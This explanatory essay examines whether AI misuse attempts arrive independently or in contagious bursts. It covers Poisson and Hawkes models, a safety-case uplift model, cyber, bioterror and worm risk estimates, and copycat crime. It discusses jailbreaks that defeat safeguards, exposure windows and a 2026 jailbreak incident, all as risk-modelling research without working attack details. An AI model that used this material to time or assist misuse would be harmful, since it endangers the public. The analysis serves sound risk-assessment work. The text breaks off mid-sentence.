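# Are AI misuse attempts independent events or contagious bursts?

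## Misuse attempts and the ways their timing can be modelled

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to write malware, plan an attack or make a sexual image of a real person. Analysts usually start estimating the harm from a model by multiplying the number of misuse attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage that a success does. The product is the expected harm, which is the average over all the ways the year could go. The number of attempts doesn't show how they are spread over the year. Twelve attempts could come roughly once a month or all in the same month.

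Suppose a risk analyst expects about one serious misuse attempt a month, and then someone publishes a jailbreak, a technique that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. There might still be one attempt in the coming month, but with a better chance of success. Or there might be five, because the news draws people in or because the first people to use the technique inspire others. The developer can perhaps take a few weeks to find a good fix if the number stays at one, but if it jumps to five, most of the year's harm may happen in those weeks.

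Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many people who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X, because reporting them through the companies' programmes would require silence. They also warn against posting a powerful jailbreak openly, since bad actors could use it before the developer patches the model. The damage from such a post depends partly on how many bad actors respond and how fast.

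In June 2026 the US government had to judge a jailbreak within days. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards, the government learned of their report, and on 12 June it put the model under export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and argued that such a finding did not justify a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Both arguments concern what the jailbreak gives an attacker and do not address how many attackers would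 have tried to use it.

The severity scale that Anthropic then drafted with other companies has the same gap. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for ease of discovery. This score is the closest the scale comes to forecasting attempts, but it is a weak forecast because almost nobody may be interested in a technique that is easy to find.

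### What counts as an attempt

A misuse attempt is a deliberate effort by a person or group to cause harm with the help of an AI system, whether or not it succeeds. Ten people working together on one plan count as one attempt, but if ten strangers each try the same method for their own ends, that counts as ten.

Using a jailbreak is not necessarily a misuse attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts designed to get past safeguards, and separately defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. Many people jailbreak models without intending harm, including researchers whom developers pay to look for weaknesses. Counting jailbroken conversations can therefore overstate the number of misuse attempts, while counting known jailbreaks can badly understate it, because thousands of people can use the same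 technique. This is especially true of universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests, whereas narrow ones unblock a single behaviour.

Attempts also differ greatly in length. Someone who wants a sexualized picture of a classmate can get one seconds after typing a request, while someone who wants a weapon needs weeks or months, some materials, and the persistence to continue after failures. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses "attempt" only for cases where a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes the request for a picture.

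There is no strong reason to expect misuse that takes seconds to follow the same pattern in time as misuse that takes months. Casual misuse can respond to news almost at once. If a jailbreak for an image model appears on Monday morning, requests could spike by Monday evening, because passing curiosity is enough to prompt them. Few people will spend two months on a plan that first occurred to them on Monday. One might therefore guess that casual misuse clusters more tightly around events than effortful misuse does. But a jailbreak might also revive stalled projects or shorten months of work to days.

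Long attempts are also harder to model because they can end months after they begin. Suppose ten people start weapons projects in the same week, and the projects take between one and six months. The starts are tightly clustered, but any resulting attacks would be spread over five months, and someone who had only the attack dates might see no cluster. A jailbreak can also help people who began before it existed. When Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of safeguards, a person halfway through an attempt starts making faster progress, so expected harm rises even if nobody starts a new attempt.

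The length of an attempt also affects whether the developer can respond in time. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a developer needs up to a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access. They judge this too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, but workable if the attempt takes months. The exposure window is the time from when attackers can use a jailbreak until the developer fixes it or withdraws access. A short window can leave enough time for a burst of casual misuse, but mostly not for a burst of weapons projects, unless the jailbreak gives people everything they need before the window closes.

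### Three things that "independent" can mean

Risk models often treat misuse attempts as independent. "Independent" covers at least three separate claims, and a model can be right about one and wrong about the others.

The claim about timing is that no attempt makes another more or less likely, either soon afterwards or much later. This is false if people imitate attacks they read about, or if an arrest frightens others off. In the second case, attempts would be further apart than they would be by chance alone.

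A different claim is that the outcome of one attempt carries no information about the outcome of another. If ten attempts each have a 10% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten people instead rely on the same jailbreak, which has a 10% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for no one, the chance of at least one success drops to 10%, but any success comes with nine more. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so expected harm is the same if each success does the same damage, but the chance of a catastrophe is very different. Outcomes can be linked in this way even if the ten people chose their dates without any knowledge of one another.

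The remaining claim is that the risk model's inputs, which are the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, do not rise and fall together. If they do, even the estimated average can be wrong. For example, half of all years might be quiet, with 6 attempts and a 2% chance of success each, while in the other half a jailbreak is public and there are 18 attempts with a 10% chance each. The averages are 12 attempts and 6%, and multiplying them gives 0.72 successes a year. But quiet years average 0.12 successes and the others 1.8, so the correct average is 0.96, a third higher. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because most attempts come in the years when they are most likely to succeed.

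*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates the risk of each kind of cyberattack from the number of actors, the attempts each actor makes per year, the chance that the steps of the attack succeed, and the damage per success. It draws many random samples from a joint distribution over these factors, which gives the probability of each combination of values. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), fits the distributions to experts' uncertainty and combines them in the same way. A joint distribution can link the factors, so that high attempt counts tend to go with high success rates, but it can also treat them as independent. Because attempts enter as a yearly figure, linking the factors still wouldn't show whether the attempts all come in January or are scattered through the year.

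### How much bunching chance produces

The standard model of events that are independent in their timing is the Poisson process. Its main ingredient is the intensity, the rate at which one expects events at a given moment, given what has happened so far. In the notation of Daw and Pender (2020), in *An Ephemerally Self-Exciting Point Process*, the intensity at time $t$ is $\lambda_t$, and for a very short stretch of time $\Delta$

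$$P(\text{one event between } t \text{ and } t+\Delta \mid \text{history up to } t) \approx \lambda_t\,\Delta .$$

In the simplest Poisson process, $\lambda_t$ is constant and does not depend on the history. At 12 attempts a year, the chance of an attempt on any given day is about 3.3%, whether the last attempt was the day before or half a year earlier.

Independent attempts with a constant intensity still bunch together, because a constant intensity means that an attempt is equally likely in any two periods of the same length, not that attempts are evenly spaced. Attempts that came exactly a month apart would be very strongly dependent, since an analyst could use the date of each one to predict the next.

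The amount of bunching is easy to work out. At 12 attempts a year the expected number per month is 1 (treating all months as equally long), and the chance of exactly $k$ attempts in a month is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

| Attempts in a month | Chance | Expected months per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 37% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.0 |

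A typical year therefore has four or five months with no attempts, and there is a 63% chance that at least one month has three or more. The probability of exactly one attempt in every month of a year is about 1 in 160,000. Gaps between attempts average a month, but about one in five is shorter than a week.

If the analyst counts three attempts in the month after the Monday jailbreak, instead of the usual one, she has only weak evidence of a wave, because chance alone would produce three or more in 8% of months. Five or more would be better evidence, since that happens by chance in about one month in 270. But these figures apply only if she picked the month because of the jailbreak. If she searched the year's records for the busiest month and then looked for a jailbreak to explain it, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one of the twelve months reaches five by chance, which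 is about 4%.

### Bunching beyond chance

In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean. Counts with a variance-to-mean ratio above 1 are overdispersed, which could have several explanations. One is imitation, where each attempt makes others more likely for a while, as in a self-exciting, or Hawkes, process. Another is a shared trigger, such as a tool release or a published jailbreak, that prompts many people to act who may not know about each other. A third is lasting differences between periods or groups. Attempts may be more common in some years than in others, or come mostly from a few determined organizations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and a group like that could supply a large share of attempts year after year.

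People easily overlook lasting differences as an explanation. Suppose that the expected number of attempts is 0.25 in half of all months and 1.75 in the other half. The overall average is still one a month, and the attempts within each month are independent. But compared with a constant rate of one a month, the share of months with no attempts rises from 37% to 48%, the share with three or more from 8% to 13%, and the variance-to-mean ratio from 1 to about 1.56. An analyst who assumed a constant rate could mistake this for contagion.

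The explanations can also be true at the same time. Daw and Pender describe the dynamic contagion process, a model from credit risk research in which the intensity jumps both after the process's own events and after outside shocks. The best response depends on which kind of jump dominates. If imitation causes the bunching, stopping one attempt early, or keeping it out of the news, also prevents some of the attempts that would have followed. If the attempts all stem from a published jailbreak, stopping one doesn't prevent the others, and the developer has to fix the jailbreak.

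## The case that attempts are independent and evenly spread

Published models of AI misuse mostly leave out imitation and shared triggers. They start from a yearly number of attempts and either spread the attempts evenly over the year or don't specify when they occur. Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed version of this approach, with equations, a list of assumptions, and a simulation of the months after a universal jailbreak appears.

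The paper presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A hypothetical developer wants to show that, with safeguards running, the expected harm from misuse of its AI assistant stays below some threshold. It estimates this harm with what the paper calls an uplift model.

### From persistence to expected harm

Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs. They estimate the expected number of attempts in a year, $a$, and the expected damage per success, $D$. They also estimate how long people keep going before they give up. The time that someone invests in an attempt is a random variable $T$ with probability density $f_T(t)$, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$. Expected harm per year is then

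$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt .$$

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people persist for each length of time. The curve $p(t)$ comes in three versions: one for a world without the assistant, one for the assistant without safeguards, and one for the assistant with them. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The printed equation for the no-assistant case uses the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. This is apparently a slip, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

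In this model safeguards don't stop anyone outright. They cost people time. The developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and measures how long they need to get a set of harmful requests answered. The result is $E(r)$, the time it takes to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a person with an unsafeguarded assistant would make $Q$ requests per unit of time, then $r$ requests would take $r/Q$, and the safeguarded curve follows from

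$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

People facing safeguards take longer to reach the chance of success they would have had without them, and many will have given up by then.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose there are 12 attempts a year, and half of the people stop after one month, 40% after three months and 10% after twelve. With an unsafeguarded assistant, these groups have a 1%, 10% and 40% chance of success, respectively. The average is 8.5%, or about one success a year. Now suppose that safeguards add two months of evasion to every month of useful work. The three groups then get only ten days, one month and four months of useful work, and their chances fall to zero, 1% and 15%. The average falls to 1.9%, or 0.23 successes a year. If the same people would manage 0.08 successes a year without any AI,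 the assistant adds about 0.15. The developer multiplies that by $D$ and compares the result with its threshold.

### What the yearly estimate needs

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. Two are that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, uniformly distributed over time, and that each attempt is independent of the rest. The other four are that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, that safeguards don't change which requests people make or in what order, and that people make a fixed number of requests a day. They write that some of the six are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

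These two assumptions come very close to a Poisson process with a constant rate. If such a process has produced exactly 12 events in a year, their dates are distributed like 12 dates picked independently at random. Fixing the yearly total removes only the variation between one year and the next, so monthly counts vary slightly less than in an unrestricted Poisson process, with a variance-to-mean ratio of 11/12 instead of 1.

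The yearly estimate doesn't really need either assumption, because expected values add up whether or not the events are linked. Suppose nine years in ten have no attempts and the tenth has 120, because each attempt inspires more. The average is still 12 a year. If each attempt has the same chance of success and does the same damage as before, expected harm is the same as with one attempt a month. An analyst who only wants the long-run average can therefore ignore contagion, provided $a$ is right.

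The estimate may well be right even if the analyst has never thought about contagion. Analysts often base $a$ on past cases, which include imitations as well as originals. If a fifth of last decade's attempts were copies, the average already includes them. This is probably the best argument for ignoring links between attempts when estimating a year's harm, but it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful in the month after someone publishes a universal jailbreak. It also assumes that attempts are not most frequent when they are most likely to succeed, because multiplying averages gives the wrong answer in that case.

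### Three months from jailbreak to threshold

The simulation does depend on when attempts occur. Clymer and colleagues draw the start times of attempts uniformly over the assistant's deployment and choose a date on which a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. They track the annualized expected harm for each day, averaged over many runs. Before the jailbreak, this figure climbs for months and levels off, because the first attempts take time to succeed. After the jailbreak, it climbs again towards a higher plateau.

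With the paper's example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak. The developer's one month for repairs would therefore end two months before that. The authors describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and the three-month figure also depends on the chosen settings.

The simulation makes three more assumptions. First, once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves as if it had never had any. Second, how fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on its current level and on which assistant is available. Third, the jailbreak does not change the "rate or spacing of attempts". This last assumption rules out both imitation and a shared trigger when either would matter most.

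It does less damage than one might expect, because the three-month lag between the jailbreak and the harm comes from how long attempts take. When the jailbreak appears, people midway through an attempt only speed up, and those who start that day begin from nothing, so nobody's chance of success jumps immediately. The same lag would hold back anyone the jailbreak attracted. A newcomer who needs three months of help can't succeed within a one-month exposure window. A large enough surge of newcomers would still shorten the lag, and for misuse that takes only days the lag disappears. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open question.

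The simulation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives everyone midway through an attempt the full benefit of the jailbreak on the day it appears. In reality, some would hear of it weeks later and others never would. This partly offsets the simulation's omission of newcomers, but there is no way to tell by how much. The safety case cites only "expert assessment" for its claim that the simulation's assumptions are conservative, and no expert has made that assessment, because the developer is hypothetical.

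### How other models count attempts

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attacks include phishing by hobbyists, ransomware against small and large companies, and espionage by the most capable states. The number of attackers and the attempts per attacker are separate factors, so the effect of AI drawing in new attackers can be modeled separately from the effect of AI letting existing ones attack more often.

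Both numbers can rise as AI improves. For the model of ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors at several levels of AI capability, measured by the hardest test task the AI could solve. For the other eight models, SaferAI used a language model to simulate the experts. The attempt rate in these models therefore depends on AI capability but not on events, so neither a first spectacular success nor a wave of arrests changes the number of attempts in the rest of the year. A published jailbreak makes no difference either, because every attacker in the models has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities from the start.

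SaferAI considered methods that follow events through time, such as Markov models, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that these models need very many states and parameters that analysts can rarely observe. SaferAI chose a static network that covers one year as a whole. The paper acknowledges that more people would be expected to try an attack as its chance of success rises, and that its models don't include this link.

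One of the nine models nevertheless contains a case where one attack leads to another. An initial access broker is a criminal who steals login details and sells them to other criminals, who may use them for ransomware. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates how often buyers use the stolen details successfully and adds the harm from those later attacks to the damage done by the theft, rather than modelling them as separate events. A model without timing can account for a good deal of triggering this way, as long as someone can estimate how much harm usually follows.

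Two reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) take a similar approach to rarer and larger attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with the relevant education and money by the shares who could succeed in the laboratory and in practice, the chance per year that such a person would try, the chance of an epidemic, and the expected deaths. His central estimate is about a 1% chance of an attack per year without further help from AI, with a 90% interval from 0.1% to 8%. When he imagines an AI that coaches people through the work, he doubles the chance that a person without a doctorate in biology would try. In his model, a better tool can therefore cause a lasting increase in the yearly rate of attempts, but not a burst.

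The other report, by Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, concerns worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and in particular worms that destroy or encrypt data. It sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class $i$, the chance $p_i$ of a major attack within a year is the chance that the class is able to launch one times the chance that at least one member is willing. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

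$$P = 1-\prod_i (1-p_i),$$

which is correct if the classes act independently. Expected harm is $P$ times the damage of an attack.

Assuming independence gives close to the highest possible chance of at least one attack. Suppose each of the five classes has a 5% chance of attacking. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 23%. If either all attack or none do, it is only 5%. It can't exceed 25%, however the classes are related. Links that make attacks come together lower the chance of seeing any attack, because the same average number of attacks falls into fewer years. Treating the classes as independent is therefore a cautious choice for an analyst worried about the first attack, as long as the individual chances are right.

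Halstead and Righetti deliberately count only the first attack. They expect a first major worm to change the odds of a second, but in an unknown direction, since it could inspire copycats or frighten companies into improving their security. They call such effects "difficult to model." Counting only the first attack can miss others that come soon after it. The two most damaging worms they discuss, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared within two months of the same leak of hacking tools in April 2017, although they came from different classes of attacker.

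### Why a crowd of strangers resembles a Poisson process

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like a Poisson process whenever attempts come from many people who have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that a million people could each make an attempt this year, that each does so with a probability of 12 in a million, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The expected number of attempts is 12. How far can the true distribution of the total be from a Poisson distribution with the same mean? An inequality due to the mathematician Lucien Le Cam gives a limit. If person $i$ makes an attempt with probability $p_i$, the chance of any given outcome differs between the two distributions by at most

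$$\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Here the sum is 0.00014, so the Poisson model is off by at most about 0.014 percentage points. The approximation holds even if some people are a hundred times more likely to act than others, as long as no single person accounts for a noticeable share of the total.

A related result, the Palm–Khintchine theorem, covers when attempts happen as well as how many there are. If many actors act independently and each acts rarely, their combined timeline approaches a Poisson process, even if no single actor's timeline resembles one. One person may plan for an anniversary and another may wait for a pay cheque, but their reasons are unrelated, so the combined record looks random. Telephone engineers have long used the same reasoning to treat calls reaching an exchange as close to a Poisson process, because callers have their own reasons to call.

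The argument fits some attackers much better than others. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 criminal groups and other well-resourced organizations, 10 to 50 capable states, and about five states at the top. The argument fits those five states poorly because there are so few of them, one government can decide to launch a dozen operations in the same week, and each watches what the others do. Lone individuals come closest to the large number of independent actors that the mathematics requires, and they are also the attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

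Even for a crowd of strangers, the theorem shows only that attempts are independent, not that they are evenly spread. Calls to a telephone exchange jump at midnight on New Year's Eve, though the callers aren't reacting to one another. The calls still follow a Poisson process, but its rate has risen because everyone is more likely to call at that moment. Similarly, if a published jailbreak raises every person's chance of acting from 12 in a million to 60 in a million, the expected number of attempts rises fivefold and Le Cam's inequality still holds. Defending a constant rate requires a further argument for why news of a jailbreak would not change people's intentions.

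### Whether news can create the motive

Such an argument can be made for the most serious kinds of misuse. Hardly anyone has a motive to spend months on a project meant to kill at random, and a jailbreak supplies only the means. Righetti estimates that, among people who have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and could build a virus, 0.03 per million a year would try to use one as a weapon. That is roughly two thousand times lower than the homicide rate in the United States, which is between 50 and 80 per million people a year. If hardly anyone wants to do something, making it easier adds few attempts, and those who do want to may have been trying already.

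There is some evidence that even enormous publicity can fail to create interest. Righetti notes that the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to the Islamic State or al-Qaeda, although the world spent two years watching what a virus could do. Any jailbreak would get far less attention. But this evidence concerns two organizations with established methods and their own supporters to protect, and Righetti cautions that lone individuals may react differently.

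Righetti also gives evidence on the other side. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and people inspired by a group they did not belong to carried out half of them. Motives for violence can evidently spread within a few years. Righetti accounts for such waves, and for possible copycats, by widening the interval around his yearly rate rather than by modeling them as events. This is defensible for a yearly estimate, because a wave that builds over several years looks like a gradual change in $a$. But it would not help a developer who has to estimate how many people will act on a jailbreak within four weeks.

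The argument from rare motives also stops working as the misuse becomes easier. Many people would like to make money from fraud or embarrass an acquaintance, and some hold back only because it is too much trouble. A jailbreak could make it easy enough for them to try.

### What it would cost to include links between attempts

A reader raised the economic version of this objection when SaferAI presented its cyber models online. He suggested that attacks would soar once one proved very profitable, and that defenders who were losing a lot of money would improve their defences, making further attacks less profitable. He thought a model that multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and damages leaves out both effects, and that each could change the result greatly.

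SaferAI's researchers agreed, calling the independence of all parameters a limiting assumption. They also conceded that they did not know how attackers would behave after the first attack of a given kind, and that a single figure for attacks per actor captures this poorly. They knew they could link the parameters with a copula, a mathematical function that relates several uncertain quantities without changing the distribution of each one. But experts would have the further burden of estimating the strength of every link, and the researchers were not sure that poorly estimated links would be better than none.

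For the ransomware model alone, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability, each with a range and a written rationale, and then revise them in a second round. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine accepted. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so also asking how each pair is linked would nearly double the work, even if the links were the same at all levels of capability.

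However, this is a stronger argument against modelling every possible dependence than against modelling contagion. A simple self-exciting process needs only two numbers beyond the background rate: how many further attempts one attempt triggers, and how long the effect lasts. Nine experts could handle two more questions, but they would have little to base their answers on. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attackers reveal very little, and what they do reveal is usually about successful attacks. Targets often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and can only report the attacks they notice.

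With records this poor, an error in the number of attempts may be much larger than any error from ignoring their timing. For ricin, a poison made from castor beans, Righetti notes that public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, which is some thirty times higher. An analyst who is unsure of $a$ by a factor of thirty gains little from a refined model of how the attempts are spaced. Halstead and Righetti also argue for simple models in general. They cite forecasting research in which simple models usually did as well as complex ones or better, especially when data were sparse, and they warn that every added parameter gives the modeller another hidden way to influence the result.

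The reader still thought it better to ask experts directly for the total damage, since they would allow for soaring profits and better defences in their estimates. SaferAI replied that experts who answer such a broad question may each be picturing a different scenario, and that the experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier. It hopes to use both methods and compare them. Halstead and Righetti did so for worms. Besides the inputs to their model, they asked respondents for the total damage from all worms in 2026, first with no further progress in AI and then with AI that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of exploit. The median estimates were two to five times higher in the second case. These estimates may include damage from copycats, but nobody can tell how much the respondents allowed for it, so we can't use them to judge whether leaving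 copycats out of the model was a mistake.

The reader's two effects, imitation and defence, work in opposite directions. There is good evidence for the effect of defence. Microsoft began issuing regular security updates in 2003, explicitly in response to major worms, and large worm attacks became much rarer after 2005. But defences of this kind took years to spread, whereas a criminal can copy a profitable attack within days. The two effects may roughly cancel out over a decade, which might justify leaving out both, but within an exposure window of a few weeks, most of the imitation would come before most of the defence.

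### Setting the rate high enough

A developer can accept all of this and still keep the simple model by choosing a cautious value for $a$. Suppose an analyst expects one attempt a month but fears five in the month after a jailbreak. She can enter 60 attempts a year instead of 12. The model then assumes that every month is as bad as the worst she fears, so the estimate will be too high whatever the true pattern is. Clymer and colleagues have this kind of adjustment in mind when they write that false assumptions can be conservative.

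But if only one month in the year is bad, the true number of attempts is 16, and 60 is nearly four times too many. The developer might then restrict a useful model for everyone, or spend months on safeguards that a better estimate would have shown to be unnecessary. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". A cautious estimate also works only if the assumed surge is at least as large as the real one, and 60 attempts a year covers a fivefold surge but not a twentyfold one.

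The developer could easily change the simulation so that more attempts start after the jailbreak than before it, which would avoid exaggerating the risk in the other eleven months. But the developer would have to specify how much the rate rises and for how long, and can't derive those numbers from the mathematics of crowds or the yearly base rates.

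## The case that attempts trigger further attempts

People who hear about a misuse attempt may make one themselves, and if enough of them do, the rate of attempts rises even without a new jailbreak or tool. Criminologists have debated this kind of imitation since the late nineteenth century, when Gabriel Tarde wrote that "epidemics of crime follow the line of the telegraph". His best-known example was a series of attacks in several countries that he blamed on newspaper coverage of Jack the Ripper. Tarde's theory soon lost favour, and later criminologists mostly studied how people pick up crime from friends and relatives. Interest in the media's influence revived in the 1950s and 1960s, helped by the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how people learn by watching what others do and gain.

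*Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (Surette, 2022) defines a copycat crime as one caused by the offender's exposure to media about an earlier crime, called the "generator". Coverage of the generator creates a pool of potential copycats, some of whom act when they get the opportunity. A heavily publicized crime can inspire many copies, which can inspire copies of their own. The generator may also be fictional. If a film about a fictional AI-assisted attack inspired real attempts, the film would be their shared trigger, and this would not count as one attempt triggering another.

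### Whether imitation adds attempts or redirects them

Surette's definition of copycat crime covers people who would not have committed any crime without the coverage, and also people who would have committed one anyway but did it differently because of what they saw. The second group seems to be larger. About a quarter of adult offenders say they have attempted a copycat crime, but Surette concluded from a survey of 574 inmates that the media are more a source of instructions for people already inclined to offend than a trigger for crime. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) reviews this literature and adds that copying is more common in property crime, where instructions are useful, than in violence that expresses a person's anger or delusions, where few people have the motive.

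If imitation only redirected crime, it would not change the total number of crimes, but it could still change the number of misuse attempts. Suppose a fraudster who usually sends fake invoices reads that a gang has cloned a company director's voice with AI, and he switches to voice cloning. The number of frauds stays the same, but the number of misuse attempts rises by one because his old method didn't involve AI. A model of contagion in misuse attempts can therefore be correct even if the news turns nobody into a criminal. The added harm is smaller than the harm from the new attempt, because an analyst should subtract the harm the fake invoices would have done.

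### What would have to become public

An attempt can prompt another in several ways, each of which requires the imitator to learn something different. The simplest requires learning only that an attack is possible. Someone who assumed that AI models were too limited, or their safeguards too strong, may try after reading that another person succeeded. Only the result and AI's part in it have to be public, but a success that the victim keeps quiet about has no effect on strangers. In Bandura's account, people also learn from the consequences, so news of a failure or a quick arrest could deter imitators.

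An attempt can also give others a method to copy, if the details are public or at least circulate among people who would use them. Surette's example is "ghost riding", in which people climb out of a slowly rolling car and dance on it or beside it. Detailed instructions spread across the United States through online videos and searches, leading to thousands of traffic offences and a few deaths. Film studios were already worried about such copying in the 1930s, when, under their voluntary code, filmmakers were not to show in detail how to commit theft or arson. A news report about AI misuse can likewise describe an attack without printing the prompts, though attackers could still share them privately.

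Some attackers want fame. In *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025) describe how a person who craves attention can learn from coverage of mass shootings that the attention is immediate and almost certain, that getting it takes little skill, and that more victims bring more of it. Mass shooters who seek fame are on average 20 years old and kill 7.2 people, while other mass shooters are on average 34.5 and kill 3.0. Attackers become famous only if their name or face is public, which is why campaigns such as No Notoriety ask the media to withhold both, though coverage without them can still show that the attack worked. Fraudsters and spies want to stay unknown, so fame matters mainly for public violence and perhaps for hackers who want recognition under a pseudonym.

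Finally, an attempt can draw like-minded people together. Sympathizers who read about it may look for others who approve, and then encourage one another in a forum or chat group. This can happen even if the general public never hears of the attempt, as long as sympathizers can find the group. The route is plausible because criminologists have more evidence for imitation between people in direct contact than for imitation through the media. But it is hard to tell whether the group influenced its members, because they may have planned to attack before they joined. Mesoudi (2009), in *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide*, found a similar problem in a simulated population whose members could copy their neighbours. Copying produced clusters of suicides in one place and time, but when similar people lived near one another, partly similar clusters appeared without copying.

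Data from a psychiatric hospital give unusually direct evidence about the effect of publicity. Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, studied more than 5,000 violent incidents in a hospital where staff sound an alarm, heard throughout the building, when an incident is serious enough to need help from elsewhere. They compared what happened in other wards after incidents with and without an alarm, and found reason to suspect that the alarm itself had a considerable effect. Alarms also mark the worst incidents, which might have spread further anyway, but patients in other wards had not seen the violence. The researchers' best model allowed incidents with and without an alarm to raise the rate of incidents in other wards by different amounts.

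### The self-exciting model

The standard model of events that trigger further events comes from the statistician Alan Hawkes. Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, proposed it for epidemics, among other uses, and seismologists soon adopted it for aftershocks. In its most common form, the intensity at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(t-t_i)} .$$

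The background rate $\mu$ is the rate of attempts that no earlier attempt triggered. The times of past attempts are $t_1, t_2$ and so on. Each attempt immediately raises the intensity by $\alpha$, and the increase fades at rate $\beta$. The sum adds up what is left of the increases from all earlier attempts. If $\alpha$ is zero, the model becomes a Poisson process with a constant rate.

Suppose the background rate is 1 attempt a year, $\alpha$ is 6 a year, and $\beta$ is 12 a year, so a triggered attempt follows the one that inspired it by a month on average. When an attempt occurs after a long quiet period, the intensity jumps from 1 to 7 a year. If nothing else happens, it falls to 3.2 after a month and 1.3 after three months. If a second attempt occurs in the meantime, it adds 6 to the intensity at that time.

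The branching ratio $n$ is the average number of further attempts that one attempt directly triggers. It equals the total area under the fading increase:

$$n=\int_0^\infty \alpha e^{-\beta s}\,ds=\frac{\alpha}{\beta} .$$

In the example it is 6/12, or 0.5.

Hawkes chose the exponential curve partly because it simplifies the mathematics. It makes imitation most likely immediately after the original attempt, which may be right for someone who types a request for a picture but not for someone who needs three months to carry out a plan. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes alternatives in which the effect of an event first grows and then fades. Such a curve delays the triggered attempts but doesn't change how many there are, as long as the area under it is the same.

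### Attempts as family trees

In 1974 Hawkes and a colleague, Oakes, proved that the same process can be built in another way, which is easier to picture. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, compare it to a country whose population grows by immigration and births. Background attempts are the immigrants, and they arrive independently, as a Poisson process with rate $\mu$. Each has a random number of "children", the attempts it directly triggers, which averages $n$. The children have children of their own, again $n$ each on average, and so on. A background attempt and all its descendants form a cluster, and the average size of a cluster is

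$$1+n+n^2+n^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-n}\qquad\text{if } n<1 .$$

With $n=0.5$, the average cluster has two attempts, so a background rate of 1 attempt a year produces 2 a year in the long run, half of them triggered by earlier attempts. For any $n$ below 1, $n$ is the long-run share of attempts triggered by earlier ones. Experts can estimate this share more naturally than $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The average hides a great deal of variation. In the version that Daw (2022), in *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes*, gives, the chance that a cluster contains exactly $k$ attempts is

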